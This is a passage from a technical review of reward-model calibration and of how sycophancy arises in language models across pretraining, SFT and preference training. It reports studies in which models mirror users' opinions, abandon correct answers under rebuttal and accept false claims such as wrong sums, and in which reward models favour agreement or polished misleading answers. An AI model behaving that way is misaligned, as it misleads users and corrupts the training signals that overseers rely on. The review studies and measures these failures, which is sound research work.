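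RLBFF's reward is easier to interpret than an ordinary scalar score. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible outputs, a reward of 1.5 means that the judge gives the answer an 82% chance of meeting the criterion. Suppose it gives answer A a 95% chance and answer B a 90% chance, and that these chances are independent. If exactly one answer meets the criterion, the probability that it is A is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68.$$

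The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same number from the difference between the two rewards. On PrincipleBench, exactly one answer meets each criterion, so this difference can be clearly interpreted as a probability. That may not be true of other pairs, such as this one, where both answers have an 86% chance of meeting the criterion. Wang and colleagues say the reward provides an estimate of confidence, but they report only accuracy.

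Hong and colleagues report an unusual kind of ECE. They flipped the labels on a fraction of the example pairs and measured the fraction of new pairs on which the model followed the flipped preference. Their ECE is the average distance between these two fractions, and it fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64. It measures how closely the model's choices match the share of flipped examples, not whether the model's confidence is right. For example, if 60% of the examples are flipped, a model could correctly give the flipped label a 60% probability on every new pair. It would then choose the flipped answer every time, and its error by this measure would be 0.40.

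Their training method may still help with ordinary calibration. It adds a penalty that pulls the preference probability toward uncertainty, so the loss stops falling before confidence reaches 100%. In one version, the loss on a training pair is lowest at about 92% confidence. With 32 examples, that version reduced their steering error to 0.14, compared with 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same kind of examples.

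A written criterion doesn't always determine the label, because people disagree about which answers meet it. Pan and colleagues tested this on human ratings with a rule that one answer wins if it is better on some criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that rater's own scores for each criterion, and in 28.8% when applied to the average scores of the other raters. A judge could therefore apply the criteria as most people would and still be badly overconfident about what a particular user prefers.

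## What mixing preference datasets does to calibration

No published study seems to report a reward model's calibration with and without demonstrations in its training data. The closest measurements come from reward models trained on several kinds of preference data but no demonstrations, so they can't show what adding demonstrations would do. They do show that changing the training mixture can alter a model's confidence while its accuracy stays about the same.

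### Helpful and harmless comparisons in one model

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic collected two kinds of comparisons from crowdworkers. For helpfulness, the workers asked a chatbot for assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers trained reward models on data drawn from about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons, either alone or together with about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

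A reward model is well calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring answer as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for each score gap. The helpfulness model matched the prediction very closely. The mixed model was slightly underconfident, ranking pairs correctly a little more often than its score gaps implied.

The researchers tested each model on the kind of data it had trained on, so only the mixed model was tested on harmlessness pairs. Its underconfidence may come entirely from those pairs, in which case mixing would not have changed its confidence about helpfulness.

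Despite good calibration on familiar data, the largest model was confidently wrong about three pairs in a separate set of comparisons. Each time, it scored a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. Later reward models also penalize hedging.

### Five datasets in one model

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, used expected calibration error (ECE) to measure how mixing datasets affects calibration. They used Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets and three others, which cover chatbot conversations, answers based on web searches, and summaries. For each model size, they trained one reward model on each dataset and another on all five combined. The table also includes MORE, their proposed remedy.

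| Parameters | Accuracy: separate | Accuracy: mixed | Accuracy: MORE | ECE: separate | ECE: mixed | ECE: MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 65.5 | 62.6 | 63.3 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| 2.8 billion | 65.4 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 7 billion | 69.4 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| 13 billion | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

(The accuracies are averages of the paper's figures for the five datasets. The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to 0.7 points.)

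At 7 billion parameters, mixing slightly raised accuracy but increased ECE by about 70%. At 13 billion, accuracy was the same and ECE doubled. Zeng and colleagues conclude that mixing harms larger models less, which is true of accuracy, but mixing raised ECE most in the largest model. All of these ECE values are still much smaller than the 0.12 to 0.15 that the models had before preference training.

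Mixing may not be the only cause of the change in calibration. The team drew about 40,000 pairs from each dataset, so the mixed model trained on about five times as many pairs as each model trained on a single dataset. Longer training alone can change the size of score gaps.

The effect also varied between datasets. The team reports separate ECEs for the helpful and harmless tests at the three smaller sizes. Mixing raised ECE in four of these six comparisons and lowered it in two, so much of the average increase probably came from the other three datasets.

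### Why accuracy can miss the change

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, but its confidence depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose that 90% of raters in dataset A prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, while only 60% do in dataset B. Separate reward models trained on each dataset would learn gaps of 2.20 for A and 0.41 for B. If one model trains on equal amounts of both and can't distinguish A's prompts from B's, its best option is to predict a 75% preference for the detailed answer on every prompt, which is a gap of 1.10.

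| Dataset | Raters who prefer detail | Gap, separate models | Gap, mixed model | Confidence, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 75% (15 points too low) |
| B | 60% | 0.41 | 1.10 | 75% (15 points too high) |

Every model here ranks the detailed answer first, so mixing leaves accuracy unchanged. It does raise the ECE on each dataset from zero to 0.15. But if the developer pools the two test sets, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero.

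Mixing in a dataset with unreliable labels can also shrink the gaps. If the true chance that people prefer an answer is $q$ and a fraction $p$ of the labels are flipped, the model learns to predict

$$q' = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q).$$

With 30% of labels flipped, a reward model gives 68% confidence to a pair that should get 95%. It still ranks the preferred response higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

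In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in one preference dataset, and four reward models kept at least 93% of their best accuracy. The models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of an overconfident Llama 2 reward model on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. With half the labels reversed, the models predicted about 50% for every pair. A model like that can have an ECE near zero even though it can't tell which response is better.

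ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Zeng and colleagues blame "over-rewarding", in which reward models produce extreme gaps. But in five of six comparisons on the helpful and harmless tests, the outlying gaps on correctly ranked pairs were smaller on average in the mixed models than in the separate ones. Their results therefore don't establish that mixing made the models overconfident.

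### The MORE remedy

MORE, short for multi-objective reward learning, gives each dataset its own weight and recalculates the weights for every batch:

$$L_{\text{MORE}} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, L_{\text{pref}}(D_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

The method chooses the dataset weights $\lambda_i$ that make the combined gradient $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i$ as short as possible, where $g_i$ is the gradient from dataset $i$. To save computation, it uses only the output layer's gradients to choose these weights, then trains the whole model with them.

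For the conflicting gradients in the earlier example, (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), the weights are about 0.54 and 0.46. The combined gradient is (0.31, 0.46), and a small step along it lowers both losses by the same amount. A dataset can't dominate the update just by having a large gradient.

MORE had a lower expected calibration error than plain mixing at every model size, by 33% in the smallest model and 11% in the largest, with little change in accuracy. But the plain mixture used equal amounts of each dataset, and no baseline used tuned weights or temperature scaling. Xin and colleagues found that tuned weights could match methods like MORE on translation.

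The team also used the reward models to choose the best of four answers to each prompt, then trained language models on the chosen answers. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the language models trained with MORE won 44 to 45% of the time against those trained with the plain mixture, and lost 32 to 34%. The researchers attribute this advantage to the lower ECE.

Better calibration can't be the direct cause of the better answers. Choosing the best of four answers uses only the order of the scores, so two reward models that rank the answers identically will choose the same one, whatever their confidence. So MORE must have changed some rankings. A low ECE may be a useful sign of a good reward model, but this experiment doesn't show that calibration itself improved the answers.

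### Why ECE needs both orders of a pair

Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first. If a developer uses the model's probability that the first answer is better as its confidence, and counts a prediction as correct when that probability exceeds 50%, then every prediction above 50% is correct by definition and every one below 50% is wrong. Predictions at 80% then have an accuracy of 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model looks underconfident.

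Suppose two reward models each rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly. One is 80% confident in every ranking, and the other is 95% confident.

| Reward model | ECE with the preferred answer always first | ECE with both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 80% confident | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 95% confident | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The flawed calculation gives the overconfident model a better result. It equals one minus the average confidence in the higher-scoring answer, so a model can improve its result just by spreading its scores further apart.

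Shen and colleagues fix this by listing every pair twice, once in each order, labelled 1 if the first answer is the preferred one and 0 if it is not. For each group of predictions, they compare the average probability with the share of labels equal to 1. For the first model in the table, 100 of the 200 entries have a probability of 80%, and 80 of those are labelled 1. Randomly ordering each pair gives the same result on average. So does measuring the model's confidence in whichever answer it favours, without looking at the label.

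One-sided data is still in use. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always puts the preferred item second, so its plots of accuracy against confidence cover only half the range of probabilities. This is harmless if the confidence refers to the item the model favours.

Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that they calculated ECE correctly, although the formula in their paper, read literally, is the flawed one. If they had used the flawed formula, the higher ECE of their mixed models would indicate only lower confidence. But at 7 billion parameters, MORE had smaller outlying gaps than the plain mixture on the helpful and harmless tests and also a lower ECE. The flawed formula would tend to give a higher ECE when the gaps are smaller.

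A similar question applies to *WildReward* (2026), which reports an ECE of only 2.76%. It converts the margin between the chosen and rejected answers into a confidence, using a curve fitted on half of the test pairs. If the margin is signed, it is positive when the model was right and negative when it was wrong, so a steep enough curve can bring the ECE close to zero for any model. The reported ECE is meaningful only if the curve was fitted to the margin's absolute value.

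### Reading confidence from a written verdict

The usual measure of a judge's confidence is the probability of its verdict token divided by the total probability of all permitted verdict tokens. If the permitted verdicts are "A" and "B", and a judge gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20, its confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

The order of the answers can distort this number. A judge might give an answer 90% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 75% and removes a constant preference for one position.

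A more serious problem arises when the judge reasons before its verdict. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge writes the verdict token, so that token's probability is close to 100% even if the reasoning was weak. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that token probabilities rise above 0.999 when judges write their verdicts in a structured format.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, as the chance that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5. Three Qwen3.5 judges scored between 0.32 and 0.49, so their confidence tended to be higher when they were wrong. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it never changes which verdict has the higher confidence.

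Instead of the token probability, their alternative uses the judge's reasoning, including whether the individual checks support the verdict and whether the judge cites evidence. This raised the Qwen judges' AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70, which is still modest.

Some papers use "calibration" differently. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the scores GPT-5.4 will give its answers, and they call the agreement between predicted and actual scores calibration. By that measure, a model that predicted the judge's scores perfectly would be perfectly calibrated even if the judge were overconfident.

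### Training a judge to give probabilities

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a judge built by their employer, FuturixAI, stays calibrated while another model trains on its scores. The judge has about 26 billion parameters and a new output layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. For mathematics, the question is whether a solution's final answer is correct.

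The judge answers with the options in both orders, and the researchers average the probabilities. They then apply Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability $p$ with two fitted numbers:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

Here $a$ scales the judge's confidence, as a temperature does, and $b$ shifts all the probabilities up or down. They fitted both numbers on 1,024 labelled solutions written by four other models and got $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$. The judge's raw 90% becomes 85%, and 50% becomes 36%.

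The baseline judge was the language model on which the new judge was built, with its confidence read from the verdict token. It received the same prompt, averaging and Platt scaling as the new judge. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Across the 25,600 solutions in each run, the new judge had an ECE of 0.074 and the baseline had 0.141. Both gave too little reward on average, and the new judge's error did not grow as the solutions changed.

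| Source of the reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random rewards | 72.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key. Its 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge is within the noise, though, and the researchers did only one run with each reward. The calibrated judge was also better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so even if the lead is real, calibration might not be the cause.

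Bradley-Terry training gives meaning only to the differences between a scalar reward model's scores, so the score for one answer can mislead a developer who reads it as a probability. In the same study, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, read this way, predicted 90% where only 47% of the answers were correct. But on two benchmarks of preference comparisons, the same model gave better probabilities than FuturixAI's judge after both were recalibrated on 100 examples.

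Another option is to train the reward model to predict probabilities for quality ratings. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, doing this with a 32-billion-parameter model lowered ECE to 10.6%, which accounted for most of the fall mentioned earlier. The same step raised accuracy by more than 11 points, so some of the improvement in ECE may come from better judgments.

### What temperature scaling can repair

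Temperature scaling divides every score gap by one number, $T$, fitted on held-out pairs, so it can correct only gaps that training has stretched or shrunk by the same factor. It fails in the example with datasets A and B. On an equal mix of the two, the model's 75% confidence already matches its average accuracy, so the best $T$ is 1 and the 15-point error on each dataset remains. Separate temperatures of 0.5 for A and 2.7 for B would correct these errors, but only if the developer can tell which dataset a new prompt resembles.

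Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how well one correction carries over to other kinds of prompt. They fitted Platt scaling on mathematics and applied it unchanged to four other areas. The table shows the ECE before and after scaling.

| Type of prompt | New judge, before | New judge, after | Ordinary judge, before | Ordinary judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
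| Precise instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction helped the new judge and hurt the ordinary judge in all four areas, and the harm was greatest on precise instructions. Even the new judge remained overconfident about code. When its raw confidence was above 90%, it was right only 74% of the time, perhaps because it can't run the program. Refitting on 100 labelled code examples lowered its ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

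Calibration depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as their subject. When the researchers trained only on problems that the small model usually failed, the new judge gave the model's solutions a 28% chance of being correct on average, but only 17% were. With the same correction, the judge had been slightly underconfident on the full set of problems.

*Know What You Don't Know* describes a similar pattern in process reward models, which estimate whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. Their estimates were too high, especially on harder problems and when a weaker model was writing the solution. A correction fitted before reinforcement learning may therefore stop working as training changes the model that writes the answers.

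A single figure for a whole benchmark can hide such differences. Thies and colleagues ranked the reward models on RewardBench 2 by overall ECE and compared that ranking with the one for each category. The overall ranking matched the category rankings most closely for safety and staying on topic, and least closely for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that one small error can ruin an answer in the last two categories, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

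A developer who adds demonstrations to a reward model's training should therefore fit and test any correction separately for each type of prompt. If most of the demonstrations cover one type, their effect on the gaps may also differ across types.

### Calibration after training for sycophancy

The two suspected harms could also be linked if learning to agree with wrong suggestions makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on a question-answering language model, not a reward model. One copy of Qwen3-8B went through SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. Another went through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for agreeing with planted wrong answers and sounding certain. The original model and both copies then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

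| Version | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6 | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| SFT on correct answers | 53.9 | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Rewarded for agreement | 54.9 | 0.103 | 0.042 |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the title. The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 is well within the noise ($p = 0.38$). The training may also have been too weak to make the model very sycophantic. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo cites a small rise in the training loss as the sign that its behaviour changed.

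Matrix scaling, used for the last column, is a more flexible version of temperature scaling that can also change which option ranks first. Sahoo argues that sycophancy training leaves damage that this method can't remove, because the corrected ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.037 after ordinary SFT. But the original model's corrected ECE was higher than both, at 0.060, so the same reasoning would imply that sycophancy training made the model easier to correct.

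The SFT run is the closest of these experiments to adding demonstrations, and it changed the ECE by only 0.002. But it was a short run on trivia, and the ECE measured how well calibrated the model's confidence was in its own answers, not a reward model's confidence in its rankings.

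## Where sycophancy enters language models

If SFT makes a language model sycophantic, a reward model built on it could inherit the tendency before training on any preference data. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions. Most of their sycophancy is present by the end of SFT, but SFT seems to increase some kinds more clearly than others.

### Early evidence from PaLM

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models more likely to repeat a user's opinions. The 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, sided with the user 26.0% more often on average than its base model. Flan-PaLM had no preference training, so preference labels can't directly explain the increase. The researchers suggested that the instruction data gave the models no way to tell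 a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

Flan-PaLM also agreed with users on claims it otherwise rejected. All but the smallest version rejected claims such as "1 + 1 = 956446" nearly every time when the prompt included no user opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct.

Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy with more demonstrations. They generated true and false claims, added a user who agreed or disagreed with each, and trained the models to answer according to whether the claim was true. They kept only claims that the model could already judge correctly, because the right answers to other claims would have seemed random. After this training, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often, and the larger ones rejected false sums regardless of the user's opinion. The smallest model got worse and accepted every false sum. The effect of instruction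 data on sycophancy therefore depends on what the demonstrations contain.

### Three ways to count sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* uses three benchmarks to test the released training checkpoints of three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tulu 3 (8 billion).

The Perez benchmark measures opinion mirroring. A user gives a short biography that includes a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so a neutral model would score 50%.

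SycEval measures caving as the share of a model's initially correct answers that become wrong when it is shown a rebuttal. The model first answers a mathematics or medical question, and GPT-5.5 writes rebuttals in favor of a wrong answer, ranging from a simple contradiction to a fake citation. Half of the rebuttals follow the model's answer, and half appear before the question in a new conversation.

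ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in open-ended advice. GPT-4o checks whether each response emotionally validates the user, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the problem. Some prompts are posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen from cases where the community had decided that the poster did.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
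|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez (opinions) | Tulu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | Tulu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| SycEval (caving) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
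| SycEval (caving) | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval (caving) | Tulu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy.

Tulu's SFT score of 84.8 on the Perez benchmark is 92% of its later score of 92.0, but this percentage overstates the importance of SFT because it includes whatever sycophancy the base model already had. It is also measured from zero, although the benchmark's neutral point is 50. Measured from 50, the SFT score is only 83% of the later one. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in opinion mirroring came after preference training, when reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards added 11.7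 points.

The ELEPHANT average also leaves out three of the seven scores the researchers collected. One of these, indirectness on the Reddit posts, rose during preference training by about 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 in Tulu 3. Averaging all seven scores would turn Tulu's fall of 0.8 points into a rise of 1.5, and preference training would then have raised sycophancy in five of the nine comparisons, though still by modest amounts.

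### Caving falls on mathematics and rises on medicine

From base to SFT, opinion mirroring rose by 8 to 20 points and social sycophancy by 27 to 35, while caving fell in all three models. But the fall in caving came entirely from mathematics:

| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 86.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
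| Tulu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

One plausible reason is that a model trained on worked solutions can redo a calculation when a user objects, but has no similar way to check a medical fact. The pooled score also gives more weight to the subject in which a model answers more questions correctly. If the subjects were weighted equally, caving would fall by about 4 points in both SmolLM3 and Tulu 3, instead of 12.5 and 8.1 points respectively.

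SmolLM3 also has a checkpoint from mid-training, the stage between pretraining and SFT. Opinion mirroring was already 96.1% at that checkpoint, and SFT lowered it. Caving had dropped to 24.5%, and SFT more than doubled it. The mid-training data consisted of reasoning examples, which pair prompts with worked answers, so instruction data may still have caused the rise in opinion mirroring, but earlier than the table suggests.

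### How comparable are the base models' scores?

Base models haven't learned to take turns in a conversation, so the researchers gave them plain text to continue. Only 15% to 48% of the ELEPHANT answers were coherent and addressed the user's situation, and the base scores in the table include only those answers. Counting every answer would lower SmolLM3's base score from 41.2 to 30.0. Both scores are far below its 76.6 after SFT, so the increase in social sycophancy is probably real.

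The base models' scores for caving are less trustworthy. When a rebuttal followed the first answer, the text given to a base model ended with the label "Revised Answer:", while a chat model could reply in any form. The label implies that the answer should change, which may have made the base models cave more often.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their fully post-trained versions the same prompts, which contained misleading cues such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. Four of the five base models switched to the wrong answer less than 5% as often as their post-trained versions. The exception, Qwen2.5, switched more often as a base model.

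A model's firmness further complicates these comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one,

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}),$$

and call the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead the "push". The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5. It caves. If training raises the gap to 4 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer, even though the user now influences it twice as much.

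De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that post-training mainly strengthened models' preference for the true answer, making its lead over the false answer about two to twenty times as large. Large models usually became more robust to pressure as a result, but small ones sometimes became less robust. A lower caving rate after SFT therefore doesn't show that a model gives the user's opinion less weight.

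### Different objections give different answers

SycEval's rebuttals always name a wrong answer. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answer when a user says only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every post-trained checkpoint abandons its answer more often than its base model does. In the Tulu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint abandoned its answer most often, and preference training made this less frequent. SFT can therefore make a model more likely to give in to an objection that offers no alternative answer, even as its SycEval score falls.

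In OLMo 3, by contrast, caving rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after preference training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using 11 such challenges on questions that every tested model first answered correctly. On SycEval, the rise between the same checkpoints had been only 3.3 points.

A further experiment tested the cause by changing the training data. About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs matched a preferred answer from a large Qwen model with a rejected answer from a tiny one, and the large model was far more sycophantic. Preference training on these pairs alone produced a caving rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half of the original increase. In this recipe, preference training was the main cause of caving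 to bare objections, although almost none of the pairs showed a user challenging an answer.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints and found that most already yielded to users before post-training. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then measured how much more often the model changed it after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3, this difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction examples entered the data. In another model, Apertus, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. The timing is consistent with instruction data making models more sycophantic, but other parts of training changed at the same time.

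### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

*Don't Blame The Preferences* also examines which training data might teach sycophancy. The researchers took 450 Perez questions and gave each model two versions of every question, one ending with the letter of the answer that agrees with the user and one with the other letter. They recorded the model's internal state at that letter and averaged the differences:

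$$v = \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\bigl[a(p_i, c_{\text{agree}}) - a(p_i, c_{\text{disagree}})\bigr].$$

Here $a(p_i,c)$ is the internal state in one layer after question $p_i$ and letter $c$. The result, $v$, is a candidate "sycophancy direction".

To test it, they added multiples of $v$ to each model's internal states as it answered 20 new prompts, such as one about a plan to propose during a friend's wedding vows. Adding a large multiple raised an AI judge's sycophancy rating from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tulu 3. It had almost no effect on OLMo 3 in the layer chosen for the data analysis (27.2 to 28.0). Random directions of similar strength changed the ratings by no more than 4 points on average.

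The direction may partly represent a general tendency to agree. When pushed strongly, the models tended to choose "Agree" even when siding with the user meant disagreeing with a claim. The 20 prompts can't distinguish this tendency from sycophancy, because all of them ask for agreement.

The researchers then gave each model samples of its training data and measured how far its average internal state lay along the direction:

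$$s(x) = (\bar a(x) - \mu)\cdot \hat v,$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the average state over example $x$, $\mu$ is the average over all the sampled data, and $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

| Model | SFT data | Preference data | Preferred minus rejected answers | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 17 |
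| Tulu 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 7 |

SFT and preference data had the same average sycophancy score in SmolLM3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 and SFT data scored higher in Tulu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets, and the models saw many more SFT examples than preference examples. The researchers therefore argue that most exposure to sycophancy happens during SFT.

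That argument has some weak points. A score of zero is the average of the sampled data, so multiplying scores by the number of examples doesn't give a meaningful total. Also, preference training works on the difference between two answers, and the preferred answers scored higher in all three families.

The top datasets don't look especially sycophantic, either. SmolLM3's top dataset consists of summaries, including summaries of friendly emails. The top datasets for OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 consist of math problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the pool. The researchers note that high-scoring examples often contain named people and words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a warm tone.

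They describe the scores as suggestive, not causal, because they didn't remove any dataset and retrain a model without it. Blank and colleagues tried something similar with OLMo 3's preference data. They removed up to 60,000 pairs that best matched the internal change between the SFT and preference-trained models, and caving barely fell. Other AI models also wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so some of the sycophancy attributed to SFT may originally come from preferences.

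### From answering to scoring

Reward models inherit some values from their starting models, but sycophancy may not carry over, because preference training decides how a scalar reward model's new output layer uses what the starting model has learned. With a linear layer, the score is $r = w \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the internal state and $w$ is the layer's weights. If an agreeing answer lies $d$ units further along the sycophancy direction than a correction does, that difference adds

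$$(w \cdot \hat v)\,d$$

to the agreeing answer's score relative to the correction's. The sign of $w \cdot \hat v$ determines whether the reward model rewards or penalizes agreement. A starting model that clearly represents agreement could even help a reward model learn to penalize it, if the preference data included enough mistaken users and preferred the answers that corrected them.

Without such examples, $w \cdot \hat v$ could become positive by accident. If raters like warm answers and the direction $\hat v$ partly reflects warmth, training would make the reward model favour both warmth and agreement, even if no label had rewarded agreement with a mistake. This is a realistic possibility because preferred answers have higher scores. Preference labels may also favour agreement directly.

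A judge is closer to an answering model because it gives its verdict through the same text output that SFT trained. But comparing two finished answers is a different task from defending its own answer.

Models trained from the same base can also cave on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict the fifth of questions that would most strongly affect the final 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. Their predictions were 90% precise when they used that model's own preference-trained checkpoint, but 50% precise when they used a model another developer had trained from the same base. A reward model is also trained further from its starting checkpoint, so that checkpoint's average score is a poor guide to which questions the reward model will cave on.

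A direct test of whether the sycophancy that appears during SFT carries over to reward scores would be to train reward models from successive checkpoints on the same preference pairs, then compare how often they prefer answers that give in to a user's wrong suggestion. Malik and colleagues have already trained such a series of Llama and Tulu reward models. Adding right and wrong user suggestions to their evaluation would make this comparison possible.

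## Sycophancy measured in reward models

When a user suggests a wrong answer, reward models often start to prefer it. In a test of five reward models on four datasets, this happened on 12% to 87% of the questions that a model had ranked correctly without the suggestion. Biased preference labels are the best-supported explanation. The starting model also seems to matter, but the available comparisons don't separate the effect of its instruction data from the effects of its pretraining and other characteristics.

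### How biased labels produce a biased reward

Suspicion of preference labels goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* summarizes them as finding that an answer was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Fein and colleagues report that they also found that reward models often preferred agreement to a correct answer.

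*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* turns this into an exact condition. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can teach a reward model to favour one group over the other. The condition therefore averages the log-odds over these mixed pairs:

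$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correction}} \mid x)}{1 - P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correction}} \mid x)}\right].$$

The average is over answers that the language model would write. If raters behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, agreeing answers score exactly $B(x)$ higher than corrections on average. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B(x)$ is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points.

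Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still not receive a bonus. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that raters choose it only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of mixed pairs, but $B(x)$ is −0.09 because the crude answer's lopsided losses outweigh the other answers' narrow wins.

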